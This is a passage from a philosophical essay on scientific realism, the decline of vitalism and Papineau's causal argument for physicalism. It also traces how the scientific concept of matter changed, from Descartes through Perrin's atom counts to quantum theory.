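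The result did not refute every kind of ether. The Earth might drag the ether along with it, although Bradley's aberration of starlight would then be hard to explain. George FitzGerald and Lorentz each suggested that objects moving through the ether shrink slightly in their direction of motion, just enough to hide the effect. In 1905 Einstein obtained the same predictions without an ether. Profumo (2026), in *Cosmology as Representation*, notes that physicists dropped the ether because other formulations had made it dispensable, not because the theory had stopped organising the phenomena.

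The change was perhaps less drastic than the loss of the words "caloric" and "ether" suggests. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, asks us to imagine that physicists had kept both words and changed their meaning, as they did with "atom", which originally meant something that cannot be divided. Judging by whether a term survived can lead us to underestimate or overestimate how much a theory changed.

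### Structural realism

Fresnel's equations were Poincaré's main example of relations that last while the things they relate stay hidden. He wrote in 1900 that physicists now called electric current what they used to call motion, but that the equations remained true. John Worrall revived this view in 1989 as structural realism, which he hoped would do justice to both sides. On his account, the equations survived because they describe real relations, which explains the theory's success, but the pessimist is right that the ether did not survive. Votsis and Schurz reach a similar conclusion about two of the successes of the caloric theory.

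Vickers noticed that his own test seems to lead realists to credit only a theory's mathematics. The test gives a claim no credit when a weaker one would do, and the bare mathematics may always be weak enough. Alai denies that this conclusion follows for every hypothesis.

The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that a claim about pure structure amounts to very little. Suppose a theory's only claim is that some relation or other arranges four objects in a row. Any four objects satisfy this, because we can list their names in any order and take "comes earlier in the list" as the relation. The same goes for more complicated structures. If we remove the meaning from all of a theory's words for unobservable things, and claim only that some things are related in the way the theory describes, the claim is true whenever the observations fit and there are enough things in the world. The only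 thing it adds about the unobservable is how many things there must be.

Structural realists can avoid this by specifying which relations they mean, such as relations between the strengths of waves, but then they claim to know something about the things as well. As with the direction of Mars, any later theory had to get the measured brightness and angles right, so the survival of Fresnel's equations is not very surprising in itself. Maxwell's theory also kept Fresnel's claim that something in a ray of light oscillates at right angles to the ray. This is more interesting, because nobody can observe the oscillation directly and the claim is not purely about structure.

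Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, adds that an equation can survive without describing anything important. Under Francis Galton's law of inheritance, published in 1897, each parent contributed a quarter of a child's heritage, each grandparent a sixteenth, and so on back through the generations. Geneticists can still recover Galton's fractions as averages over a population, but they do not think the fractions describe how inheritance works.

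Profumo instead looks for structure in whatever stays the same across all the theories that fit the observations equally well. This is safer than trusting the equations of a single theory, but it leaves us with less to believe about what the world contains.

Materialists would give up a lot for this kind of safety. If physics describes only how things are related, it does not tell us whether the things themselves are entirely physical. Bertrand Russell, whose views Newman was criticising, thought that physics does not settle the inner character of matter and that mental events might be examples of it.

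### Do realists choose the good parts by hindsight?

Stanford's main complaint about selective realists is that they use present science twice, first to decide which parts of an old theory were true and again to decide which parts produced its successes. That the two judgments agree is therefore unsurprising. He also points out that realists need a test that scientists can apply in advance. Without one, we cannot tell which parts of our current theories to trust, even if every past theory had some good parts.

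He supports this with cases in which eminent scientists misjudged what their theories needed:

- Lavoisier thought it difficult to conceive of the effects of heat without a real, material fluid.
- Maxwell argued that light and other forms of energy take time to travel from one body to another, so there must be a substance that holds the energy on the way.
- In 1892 the German biologist August Weismann argued that different cells must receive different parts of the hereditary material, since otherwise they could not develop differently. In fact nearly all our cells contain the same genes and use different ones.

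Maxwell's case is awkward for Psillos, who holds that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along because the field does what the ether was supposed to do. As Stanford observes, Maxwell explicitly denied that anything but a material substance could do it. Stanford also doubts that it helps to say an old word referred to something real. If scientists can refer to something and still get almost everything else about it wrong, we have little reason to trust what they now say about electrons.

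Psillos replied in 2009 that the sources of a theory's success can be identified without looking at its successor, and the orbit of Mercury is a good example. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves forward by about 574 arcseconds a century. Astronomers using Newton's theory had calculated that the pull of the other planets accounts for 531 of these. While Einstein was still looking for a new theory of gravity, he accepted this figure, credited it to Newton's law of attraction and the planets' effects on one another, and required his own theory to agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak. In November 1915 he found that general relativity accounts for the other 43. He had therefore identified the good part of Newton's theory before he had the theory that replaced it.

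One example does not show that scientists usually judge this well, and Stanford gives three in which they did not. But the calculation for Mercury explicitly uses the law of attraction and the masses of the planets, while the brightness of reflected light can be calculated without specifying what the ether is made of. Maxwell, Lavoisier and Weismann each argued that something had to exist because they could not conceive how things would work without it. This suggests a rule scientists could follow at the time: trust the quantities they calculate with more than the things they cannot imagine doing without. The rule is not perfect, since Carnot used the conservation of caloric in his proof.

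Arguments about the mind often depend on what people can conceive. Some dualists cannot see how matter could feel pain, and some materialists cannot see how anything non-physical could move an arm. Lavoisier's mistake in treating heat as a fluid and Maxwell's in thinking light needed an ether are a reason to give both arguments less weight.

Even if scientists can pick out the parts of a theory that will last, Chang argues that survival does not establish that those parts are true. A belief might last because nobody has found a way to test it. Psillos answers that when a growing body of claims survives and keeps producing successes, the best explanation is that the claims are roughly true. This is the no-miracles argument again, applied to the surviving claims.

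### Drude's theory and two errors that cancelled

*Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero, 2025) describes a theory whose success seems to be due to coincidence, an explanation realists usually consider too unlikely. In 1853 Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz found that metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well, and that the ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity at a given temperature is nearly the same for all of them. Ludvig Lorenz later showed that this ratio is proportional to temperature, so dividing it by the temperature gives nearly the same number for every metal, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. Measured values at 0 °C range from 2.12 × 10⁻⁸ for sodium to 2.90 × 10⁻⁸ for niobium.

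Paul Drude explained this in 1900, three years after the discovery of the electron. He treated the electrons in a metal as a gas of tiny balls that fly about and bump into heavy, stationary ions. The derivation has four steps:

1. The electrical conductivity is *ne*²*τ* ÷ *m*, where *n* is the number of electrons in a given volume, *e* the charge of each, *m* its mass and *τ* the average time between collisions.
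2. The heat conductivity is *v*²*τc* ÷ 3, where *v* is the electrons' speed and *c* their heat capacity, the heat needed to warm the electrons in that volume by one degree.
3. Dividing the second by the first, and then by the temperature *T*, gives *mv*²*c* ÷ 3*ne*²*T*. The collision time, which Drude did not know, has cancelled out.
4. In an ordinary gas *mv*² is 3*kT* and *c* is 3*nk* ÷ 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. The result is 1.5 × (*k* ÷ *e*)², or 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

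That is a little less than half the measured value, but nobody before Drude had explained why the number should be constant. A calculation error doubled his published figure, bringing it close to the measured value.

Electrons in a metal do not behave like an ordinary gas. Arnold Sommerfeld applied quantum mechanics to them in 1928. No more than two electrons can share an energy level, so they fill the levels from the bottom up, and those at the top move about ten times as fast as Drude thought. Only the few near the top can take up heat, so their heat capacity is about a hundred times smaller than he thought. Drude's value for *v*² was a hundred times too small and his value for *c* a hundred times too large, and the formula multiplies them. Pizzochero works out what happens if we correct only one of the errors:

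| Electron speed | Heat capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drude's | Drude's | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sommerfeld's | Drude's | About 100 times too large |
| Drude's | Sommerfeld's | About 100 times too small |
| Sommerfeld's | Sommerfeld's | 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ |

The two theories in the middle rows contain more truth than Drude's but make much worse predictions. Truth and predictive success therefore do not always increase together, although a simple form of realism would lead us to expect them to.

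Drude succeeded partly because he was right that the same moving electrons carry both charge and heat, an idea that Sommerfeld's theory kept. This is why good conductors of charge are also good conductors of heat, and why the collision time cancels. A selective realist can give Drude credit for this, but the size of the number depended on the two errors. Pizzochero also doubts that a structural realist can account for the number, because Drude made the speed vary with temperature and the heat capacity constant, when the reverse is true.

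Sommerfeld himself had a similar and more striking piece of luck in 1916, when he derived a formula for the fine splitting of the lines in hydrogen's spectrum by assuming that the electron moves round the nucleus in ellipses. There are no such orbits, and he did not know about the electron's spin, which is part of the modern explanation. Yet Paul Dirac's quantum theory of 1928 gave exactly the same formula. Many physicists attribute the match to errors that cancel, and Stefan Keppeler supported them with a detailed calculation in 2003. Vickers argues instead that Sommerfeld's theory had enough of the right mathematical structure, and that the structure it lacked does not affect the formula.

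A realist might reply that a few coincidences do not threaten the general rule, just as one student who cheats does not show that high marks are usually undeserved. Pizzochero thinks this reply is too easy, because realists have answered Laudan by examining theories one at a time and should do the same here. But physicists of Drude's time had a way to catch his error. If electrons had the heat capacity he assumed, warming a typical metal would take about 50% more heat than it actually does. This discrepancy revealed the mistake that had cancelled out in another calculation, and physicists knew about it long before Sommerfeld explained it.

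## Vital force and how materialism became the majority view

Vital force was biology's counterpart to caloric and the ether. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, many leading physiologists believed that living bodies contain this force, that stones and flames lack it, and that a body decays without it. Anyone who thought that such a force moved matter had a good reason to reject materialism. Scientists gave up vital forces only gradually, and materialism did not become common among philosophers until the 1950s and 1960s. Its popularity is therefore itself the result of a change in expert opinion.

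### What vital forces were supposed to explain

Newton had described gravity by its effects without explaining what causes it, and later scientists proposed other forces in the same way. *The Completeness of Physics* (Spurrett, 1999) lists forces for magnetism, the cohesion of solid bodies, fermentation, the origin of micro-organisms and the responses of living things. The Swiss physiologist Albrecht von Haller attributed "irritability" to muscle because a muscle contracts when pricked, even outside the body. In 1781 the German naturalist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach proposed a "formative drive" after watching polyps, small freshwater animals, regrow parts he had cut off. He compared it to gravity because both terms name a cause known only from its effects.

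Belief in a vital force was reasonable at the time. A corpse rots, although it contains the same substances as the living body did an hour earlier, and an egg that looks almost uniform turns into a chick. Johannes Müller and Justus Liebig, who did as much as anyone to bring experiment and chemistry into German physiology, both accepted a vital force.

But nobody used vitalism to calculate anything comparable to Laplace's speed of sound. Vitalism is a fair example of expert opinion that later changed, but not of a successful theory that proved false.

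### Wöhler's urea

In 1828 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler tried to make ammonium cyanate but obtained crystals of urea, a substance found in urine. The two compounds contain the same atoms in different arrangements. He wrote to his former teacher, Jöns Jacob Berzelius, that he could make urea without a kidney. Many textbooks describe the synthesis as the end of vitalism. The philosopher Moritz Schlick, whom Spurrett quotes, thought the synthesis had refuted "once and for all" the idea that organic compounds require a special force.

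Historians have mostly rejected the story that Wöhler's synthesis of urea disproved vitalism since Douglas McKie called it a legend in 1944. Wöhler made urea from cyanates, which chemists of the time produced from animal material such as blood and horn, so a vitalist could object that something organic had gone into the experiment. Wöhler raised this objection himself. Berzelius went on believing in a vital force, and both men were more interested in the discovery that two different substances can have the same composition. Hermann Kolbe made acetic acid from inorganic materials in 1845, and Berthelot made many more organic compounds in the following decades. But making organic compounds did not explain how bodies grow and organise themselves, which is what most vitalists had wanted the force to explain.

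### Helmholtz and perpetual motion

In 1842 two young physiologists in Berlin, Emil du Bois-Reymond and Ernst Brücke, swore to establish that only ordinary physical and chemical forces act in living things. Most of the evidence came later. Their friend Hermann von Helmholtz, an army doctor, made an important argument in an 1847 essay that gave the conservation of what we now call energy a general mathematical form. He thought the principle ruled out a vital force because such a force would make perpetual motion possible.

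The philosopher Justin Tiehen quotes a summary of this reasoning in *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*. If the life force could briefly switch off an object's weight, an animal could raise the object to any height without effort, and the object could do work as it fell once its weight returned. If the life force could switch off the attraction between carbon and oxygen, it could split carbon dioxide without using energy, and the carbon could be burned again.

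This is a good argument against a force that comes and goes freely, but a vital force could also obey the conservation of energy. William Benjamin Carpenter thought that heat and light turn into vital force, much as electricity turns into heat. *The Contribution of the Physiologist, William Benjamin Carpenter* (Hall, 1979) ranks him among the most eminent British physiologists of the mid-nineteenth century. Kelvin wrote in 1852 that animals get their energy from food, but he also thought that the will directs the motion of particles inside the body.

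### Dogs and people in calorimeters

If a vital force supplies energy, an animal should give off more heat than its food can account for. In the early 1780s Lavoisier and Laplace put a guinea pig in a chamber packed with ice, and in ten hours its body heat melted about 13 ounces of the ice. Burning enough charcoal to produce the carbon dioxide the animal exhaled in that time would have melted only a little over 10 ounces, so about a fifth of the heat was unexplained.

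Between 1889 and 1894 the German physiologist Max Rubner closed this gap with dogs. He compared two figures:

1. **The heat expected from food.** The nitrogen in a dog's waste reveals how much protein its body has broken down. The carbon it gives off, after subtracting the carbon from protein, reveals how much fat and carbohydrate it has burned. Chemists knew how much heat each of these releases.
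2. **The heat the dog actually gave off.** According to *Indirect Calorimetry*, a history of the method, Rubner measured this from the change in temperature of water surrounding the chamber.

Over 45 days the two totals differed by about half a per cent. Rubner concluded that food is the only source of a warm-blooded animal's heat. Neswald (2010) writes in *An American Physiologist Abroad* that Rubner had finally proved, at least for dogs, that the conservation of energy applies to living organisms.

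In Connecticut, Wilbur Atwater and the physicist Edward Rosa built a calorimeter for people. Sherman's *Calorimeter Experiments* describes an airtight copper chamber with outer walls of zinc and wood and air between them. Atwater and Rosa tested it with an electric heater that produced 74 kilocalories an hour, roughly as much as a resting person does. Only about 0.08% of the heat passed through the walls. Atwater and Francis Benedict then studied three people for a total of 40 days. *The Atwater Rosa Respiration Calorimeter* reports that they expected an average of 2,717 kilocalories a day from the food and measured 2,723, a difference of 0.2%.

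These results are strong evidence against a vital force that supplies a noticeable share of the body's energy, but much weaker evidence against a mind that occasionally influences the brain. The difference of 6 kilocalories a day is probably experimental error, but it is enough energy to lift a 70-kilogram person more than 35 metres. A calorimeter could not detect an influence that made only a few nerve cells fire.

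### Driesch's sea urchins

The best late argument for vitalism came from experiments on embryos. In 1888 Wilhelm Roux killed one of the first two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other cell grew into half an embryo. In 1891 Hans Driesch, a German zoologist, shook apart the first two cells of a sea-urchin embryo and expected two halves, but each cell grew into a complete, smaller larva. He also squeezed embryos between glass plates, which pushed the cells into unusual positions, and these embryos could also develop normally.

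Driesch argued that no machine could do this. The parts of a machine do different jobs, so half a machine is not a smaller working machine. Half of an early sea-urchin embryo does make a whole larva, so he concluded that something other than a machine must control its growth. He called this factor entelechy, a word he took from Aristotle. In his view, it only holds back some of the processes that could occur in the embryo and lets others go ahead, without adding energy, so neither Helmholtz's argument nor Rubner's measurements counted against it.

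The argument overlooks the possibility that half a machine can build a whole one if every part contains a full set of instructions. Weismann overlooked this too, and it was hard to see in 1900. Cells do contain such a set, and signals from their neighbours help determine which instructions they follow. Later experiments also showed that the embryo's abilities have physical limits. When Sven Hörstadius separated the upper and lower halves of an eight-cell sea-urchin embryo, the upper half usually became a hollow ball without a gut. An uneven spread of materials in the egg would explain this result, which is hard to reconcile with an entelechy that can make a whole from any part.

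### Enzymes, chemical bonds and nerves

Louis Pasteur held that only living cells could ferment sugar. In 1897 Eduard Buchner ground up yeast, squeezed out the juice and found that it fermented sugar without any living cells. In 1926 James Sumner crystallised one of the substances that drive such reactions, the enzyme that breaks down urea, and identified it as a protein.

Chemistry might still have needed a force of its own. In 1909 the chemist Walther Nernst thought that electrical forces could not account for all chemical bonds, and that there was probably another force somewhat like gravity. Spurrett largely credits Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom with disproving this, but that model worked poorly for anything more complicated than hydrogen. The disproof is better dated to 1927, when Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to show how electrical forces hold two hydrogen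 atoms together.

The research on nerves matters most for the mind. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how an impulse travels along a squid's nerve fibre. The inside of the fibre is normally at a negative voltage. A small rise in voltage lets sodium ions flow in, which raises the voltage further and sets off the next stretch of the fibre. Potassium ions then flow out and restore the negative voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley measured these currents while holding the voltage fixed and put the results into equations. From these equations, which they had built without using the measured speed of an impulse, they calculated that it should travel at 18.8 metres a second. The measured speed was 21.2.

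This left no obvious role for a mental force in a squid's nerve fibre. But nobody had followed every cell in a human brain as it made a decision, so the finding did not settle whether a mental force acts there. John Eccles, who shared the 1963 Nobel Prize with Hodgkin and Huxley for research on nerve cells, remained a dualist all his life.

### Papineau's explanation of the rise of materialism

The philosopher David Papineau thinks that materialism spread because of this research. The key idea is the completeness of physics, the claim that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, or has its chances fixed by physical causes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), he describes how scientific opinion about what can move matter has changed since the seventeenth century:

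| Period | What could move matter | Could a separate mind do so? |
|---|---|---|
| Early seventeenth century | Only the impact of other matter | No |
| After Newton | Forces of any kind | Yes, even spontaneously |
| After about 1850 | Forces that conserve energy | Yes, if it followed strict laws |
| By the mid-twentieth century | A few basic physical forces | No |

Leibniz had already used the physics of the first period to object to Descartes's view that a non-physical mind moves the body. Newton's physics removed that objection. So scientists accepted something close to the completeness of physics, gave it up and later returned to it on better evidence. A pessimist can point out that scientists might change their minds again.

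The arguments for materialism that philosophers still discuss mostly date from the 1950s and 1960s. J. J. C. Smart argued in 1959 that if sensations were not brain processes, they would fall outside the laws that explain behaviour. David Lewis and David Armstrong reasoned that pain is whatever state results from injury and causes wincing. They took that to be a brain state and concluded that pain is one. Papineau notes that such arguments fail if a non-physical mind might move the muscles, so they all depend on the completeness of physics.

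His history is a reply to the suspicion that philosophers dropped dualism partly because it had become embarrassing, as chemists did with gold-making. In *From Materialism to Physicalism*, Melnyk similarly thinks that earlier materialists such as Baron d'Holbach, writing in 1770, had very little scientific evidence for their view and that their successors have much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalism* quotes a dissenting view from the philosopher Tyler Burge, who wrote in 1993 that materialism is "not established, or even deeply supported, by science" and compared some work on the subject to political or religious ideology.

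Papineau's account fits the dates reasonably well, but other things changed in the same decades. Many philosophers of the 1920s and 1930s thought questions about what ultimately exists were meaningless, and materialism could hardly spread until that view declined. Spurrett believes the case for completeness was already overwhelming in the 1920s, which would leave a thirty-year delay to explain. *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, a philosopher's blog post, praises the theory but calls parts of the history quick and speculative. The change in scientific opinion was probably necessary for materialism to become the majority view, but it is less clear that it was enough.

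### The causal argument

The argument that Papineau and many others draw from completeness has three premises:

1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, or has its chances fixed by physical causes.
2. Mental causes have physical effects.
3. These effects do not routinely have two separate causes, each of which would have been enough.

Therefore, mental causes are physical.

Suppose you feel thirsty and reach for a glass. Your thirst moves your arm, according to the second premise, but the first implies that something physical, presumably in your brain, is enough to move it. If the thirst is separate from that physical cause, the movement has two sufficient causes. This can happen occasionally, as when two bullets hit someone at the same moment and either would have been fatal, but Gibb, in *Physical Determinability*, agrees that it is implausible as a general rule. The simplest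 solution is to accept that your thirst is the physical cause, or at least nothing over and above it.

Many materialists prefer the weaker conclusion that some physical state always constitutes thirst. A creature with a very different brain might also be thirsty, so thirst may not be identical with any one kind of brain state. Critics reply that this brings back two causes, the thirst and the brain state. Materialists usually answer that having two causes is not a problem if one consists of the other.

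Dualists can resist the argument by denying its second premise. Leibniz proposed that God had set mind and body to run in parallel, like two clocks. Others think the brain produces experiences that have no effects, so your thirst plays no part in moving your arm. Papineau, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, objects that on this view our experiences would not even influence what we say about them. Most dualists also find this view hard to accept, so they usually attack completeness instead.

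Quantum chance does not help dualists much. If earlier physical events give a nerve cell a 30% chance of firing, a separate mind that made a difference would have to change that chance, so physical events alone would not determine it. A dualist can claim that this happens, but quantum mechanics provides no evidence for it.

Even if all three premises are true, the argument applies only to things that have physical effects. It gives no reason to think that numbers are physical, for example, so it does not show that everything is.

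### Does the conservation of energy rule out a separate mind?

The completeness of physics does not follow from the conservation of energy alone, for several reasons, although many philosophers have thought it does. Daniel Dennett, for example, argued in 1991 that a non-physical mind would have to supply energy to change what brain cells do, and that it has none to supply.

The law applies to closed systems, which are systems that nothing outside affects. If a mind affects the brain, the brain is not closed, and neither is the physical world as a whole. A materialist who assumes that the physical world is closed is therefore assuming the conclusion. *In Defence of Interactionism* (Koksvik, 2006) argues that well-supported versions of the law are compatible with a mind that acts on the body.

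There might also be a mental form of energy, since the law of conservation of energy does not limit how many forms there are. The nineteenth-century idea of "nervous energy" was that mental processes store energy and release it when we act, as a stretched spring does. Papineau accepts that the law allows this, so he adds the premise that there is no separate mental energy.

According to Gibb, he needs two further assumptions. The first is that a mind cannot redistribute energy or momentum without supplying some. The philosopher C. D. Broad suggested in 1925 that a mind might do this by prompting energy to pass from one part of the brain to another. The second is that a mind can affect the body only by changing the amount or distribution of the body's energy or momentum. E. J. Lowe rejected this second assumption. Before you raise an arm, many separate chains of nerve events lead to the same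 movement, and Lowe thought your decision explains why they converge without pushing any of them. In *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, he argued that some forms of dualism are compatible even with the strongest plausible version of completeness.

### Tiehen's two invisible substances

In another of Tiehen's counterexamples, a bomber is on its way to a target. An enemy fighter would have shot the bomber down, but an escort destroys the fighter first. The escort never touches the target or sends any energy to it, yet the target would have survived without the escort. Many philosophers conclude that the escort helped cause the target's destruction. They call this double prevention, because the escort prevents something that would have prevented the bombing.

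Imagine a billiard ball rolling towards a pocket. A non-physical substance is about to stop it, but a second non-physical substance stops the first. The ball drops, exactly as it would in our world, and no physical law is broken. But the ball would not have dropped without the second substance, so the drop has a non-physical cause. Tiehen concludes that even all the truths of physics together do not entail completeness. Gibb defends a similar role for minds in the actual world, though she does not count preventing a prevention as causing the result.

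A materialist can deny that double prevention is causation by arguing that a real cause has to pass on energy or something similar. Tiehen replies that muscles may work by removing something that blocks their movement. If they do, then on this view our decisions would not cause our actions, even if materialism is true.

### What physiologists failed to find

The usual answer is that completeness, like other scientific claims, is a conclusion from experience and does not have to follow from a law. Papineau gives two arguments from experience. Forces that once looked special, such as friction or chemical attraction, have turned out to result from a few basic physical forces, so an apparent mental force probably would too. And if separate mental forces acted in the body, physiologists should have found some sign of them by now.

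Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, consider when failing to find something is evidence that it does not exist. Someone who has only visited a cellar by day has not shown that there are no bats in it. Physiologists who found no separate mental causes might likewise have been looking in the wrong place. Montero and Papineau answer that no other kind of investigation has found such causes either. They add that we may be aware of our decisions moving our bodies, but not of those decisions being something over and above the brain.

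The strength of this answer depends on what the dualist proposes. Researchers would probably have noticed a force strong enough to drive growth or movement, but they could easily miss one that slightly alters the timing of a few cells in a living human brain, since nobody can yet observe all the relevant cells at once. No experiment could reveal two substances that always cancel each other out, so the reason to reject them is that they are an unnecessary complication.

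That supports one of Tiehen's other criticisms. He notes that many philosophers find no causes in fundamental physics, where the equations work equally well forwards and backwards in time. If they are right, physics provides fewer examples of physical causes than the argument from experience seems to need. Materialists also have to show that causation itself is physical, and the causal argument cannot show this. They could appeal to simplicity instead, but Tiehen asks why they wouldn't then drop the causal argument and use simplicity to argue for materialism about the mind. He presents these as problems to solve, not as a refutation.

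Papineau offers a partial solution, which is to define completeness without mentioning causes. Completeness can be the claim that earlier physical events fix the chances of later ones by physical law, and physics has plenty of examples of that. But this does not deal with the billiard ball. Earlier physical events still determine by physical law that it drops, and the second substance still makes a difference to whether it does. So the argument has to rest partly on simplicity. This is not a serious problem, because scientists rely on simplicity whenever they reject a hypothesis designed to leave no trace.

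Spurrett thinks the best reason to accept completeness is that present science does not need non-physical forces to explain anything. He does not object to the argument that the next candidate will prove unnecessary because vital forces, chemical forces and the rest did, but he prefers not to rest the case on it. Relying on present science is safer for a materialist who is also worried about the pessimistic induction. Someone who predicts the failure of future vital forces from the failure of past ones has little ground to object when a critic does the same with theories in physics.

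## How the scientific account of matter changed

For seventeenth-century materialists, matter had to be solid, inert, impenetrable and conserved, and pieces of it could affect one another only by contact and deterministically. This summary comes from the philosophers Tim Crane and Hugh Mellor, whom Buzaglo (2024) quotes in *Two construals of Hempel's dilemma*. Physicists have since dropped nearly all of these requirements, but there are still materialists.

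### Gravity and fields

René Descartes thought that the essence of matter is to take up space, and that bodies change one another's motion only by pushing. In his physics, the total "quantity of motion", size multiplied by speed, never changes. Because this quantity does not include direction, a mind could steer a moving body without breaking this conservation law, as Vicente (2011) points out in *Current Physics and "the Physical"*. Leibniz removed that possibility by arguing that the conserved quantity includes direction, as momentum does.

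In Newton's theory, gravity acts across empty space. Leibniz and the followers of Descartes attacked it as an occult quality, their term for the unexplained powers of medieval physics. Newton himself wrote in 1693 that it was absurd to think one body could act on another through a vacuum with nothing in between. But the theory worked, and by the middle of the eighteenth century most physicists had stopped asking for a mechanism. Materialists had to give up the rule that bodies act only by contact.

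Joseph Priestley, the chemist who defended phlogiston, was also a materialist, and in 1777 he denied that matter is solid. He argued that when we press on a table we notice only that it resists, and that a repulsive force is enough to explain this. He thought this strengthened the case for materialism, because people had found it incredible that dead, solid stuff could think, and that objection is much weaker if matter consists of active powers.

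While physicists believed in the ether, a materialist could regard an electric or magnetic field as a state of some very thin substance. After 1905 a field had to be able to exist in empty space, with no substance to carry it. Two beams of light can also pass through each other, which solid bodies cannot do. But light carries energy and momentum, and it exerts pressure on whatever it hits, which Pyotr Lebedev measured in 1901. Materialists could still call light material, but only if they gave up the idea that everything consists of bodies.

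### How scientists came to accept atoms

Belief in atoms is as old as materialism, and on this point the materialists guessed well. In 1808 John Dalton used atoms to explain the weights in which elements combine. For example, 12 grams of carbon combine with 16 grams of oxygen to make one gas and with 32 grams, exactly twice as much, to make another. We would expect this if a carbon atom can combine with either one oxygen atom or two.

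Chemists could use these weights without believing in atoms, and many did. They also had trouble working out what an atom weighs. Water contains eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. If a water molecule has one atom of each, as Dalton thought, an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom. If it has two hydrogen atoms, an oxygen atom weighs 16 times as much. Until the 1860s chemists used several conflicting sets of atomic weights.

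Physicists meanwhile explained the pressure of a gas by the impacts of its molecules, but this theory wrongly predicted the ratio of specific heats that Laplace needed for the speed of sound. The ratio is 1.40 for air, but the theory gave 1.29 for molecules of two atoms that can travel, rotate and vibrate. Maxwell considered this the greatest difficulty the molecular theory had met. The prediction failed because quantum effects prevent nearly all the vibration at ordinary temperatures, which nobody could have known then.

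The sceptics had reasonable grounds for doubting atoms. The physicist Ernst Mach held that science should describe the connections between observations as simply as possible, and that atoms were at best a tool for doing so. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald wanted to replace matter with energy, and in 1895 he gave a lecture called "The Overcoming of Scientific Materialism". He argued that the laws of mechanics work equally well backwards, so if the world were only atoms in motion, a tree could turn back into a seed and a butterfly into a caterpillar. Boltzmann answered that such reversals are possible but so improbable that we never see one.

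The decisive evidence came from Brownian motion. Experimenters had tried to measure the speed of a jittering grain, without success, because it changes direction far too often. In 1905 Einstein calculated how far it should get in a given time instead:

average squared distance in one direction = *RTt* ÷ 3π*ηaN*

Here *R* is the gas constant, *T* the temperature, *t* the time, *η* the liquid's viscosity and *a* the grain's radius. Experimenters could measure all of these. The remaining quantity, *N*, is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in 18 grams of water or 32 grams of oxygen. Einstein expected a grain a thousandth of a millimetre wide to drift about six thousandths of a millimetre in a minute. It should take four times as long to drift twice as far.

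Jean Perrin tested the theory in Paris from 1908, first in a different way. Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls the molecules down while their motion spreads them out. Perrin reasoned that grains in water should form a miniature atmosphere of the same kind. He made tiny balls of gamboge, a yellow resin, sorted them by size in a centrifuge, let them settle and counted them under a microscope:

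| Height (thousandths of a millimetre) | Grains counted (relative number) | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 35 | 47 | 48 |
| 65 | 22.6 | 23 |
| 95 | 12 | 11.1 |

The number of grains roughly halves with every 30 thousandths of a millimetre of height, whereas air takes more than five kilometres to thin by half. The heavier the particle, the shorter this distance, so the ratio of the two distances shows how many times heavier a grain is than a molecule of air. Perrin could work out the weight of a grain, and from it the weight of a molecule, which gave him a value for *N* of about 6.8 × 10²³. He and his students then tracked individual grains, applied Einstein's formula and got nearly the same number. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³, so he was about 13% too high.

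In his 1913 book *Les Atomes*, Perrin listed 13 ways of finding Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole. They drew on phenomena as different as the blue of the sky, the viscosity of gases and the helium that radium gives off. The results all lay between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³. It would be an extraordinary coincidence for such different methods to agree if molecules did not exist.

Ostwald wrote in the preface to a 1909 textbook that he now accepted the grainy structure of matter. Poincaré wrote in 1912 that the chemist's atom had become a reality. Mach and Pierre Duhem, a French physicist with similar doubts, were never really convinced. The sceptics were wrong to think atoms were only a convenient fiction, though they had good reason to want better evidence than Dalton's weights.

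A pessimist can answer that the atoms Perrin counted were not the indivisible, everlasting ones of Democritus. Atoms contain electrons, and radioactive ones change into others. Materialists therefore had to give up indivisibility at almost the same time as everyone else accepted atoms. The claim that ordinary matter comes in pieces of a certain size and number has lasted. Quantum theory changed nearly everything else physicists believed about those pieces, but estimates of Avogadro's number have changed by no more than a few per cent since Perrin's successors refined it.

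### Matter that is neither permanent nor determined

In 1905 Einstein also concluded that a body's mass is a measure of its energy. A body that gives off energy *E* loses a mass of *E* ÷ *c*², where *c* is the speed of light. For burning charcoal the loss is about one part in ten billion, too small for Lavoisier's balance to detect. When an electron meets its antiparticle, the positron, both disappear and leave only radiation. The mass of ordinary things is mostly energy too, since the masses of the three quarks in a proton add up to only about 1% of the proton's mass. A materialist could no longer think of matter as permanent stuff that only gets rearranged.

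Quantum theory cast doubt on the belief that physical causes determine everything. Two atoms of Rutherford and Soddy's thorium X may be in the same quantum state, yet one may decay today and the other next week. David Bohm's version of the theory restores determinism, but it lets distant particles influence each other instantly. In every version, two particles can share a joint state that does not follow from their individual states. Materialists therefore also had to stop assuming that the parts, described separately, determine the whole.

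### Is materialism only an attitude?

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1995), in *Science, Materialism, and False Consciousness*, thinks that materialists did not know that gravity or fields were material. We measure a force by the change of motion it causes, and someone could consistently add that the cause is spiritual. If materialism were simply the belief that everything is matter as currently understood, its supporters should have given it up several times. Instead, they changed what they believed and continued to call it materialism.

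J. J. C. Smart defined materialism as the view that nothing exists over and above the entities that physicists postulate, or will postulate in better theories. Smart could not know what those future entities would be. Van Fraassen objects that if every theory in physics is eventually replaced by another that denies its entities, and this goes on forever, Smart's definition implies that nothing exists. Smart tried to add content by ruling out emergent properties, which belong to a whole and do not follow from its parts. But the joint states of quantum theory look much like emergent properties, and no materialist treated them as a defeat for materialism.

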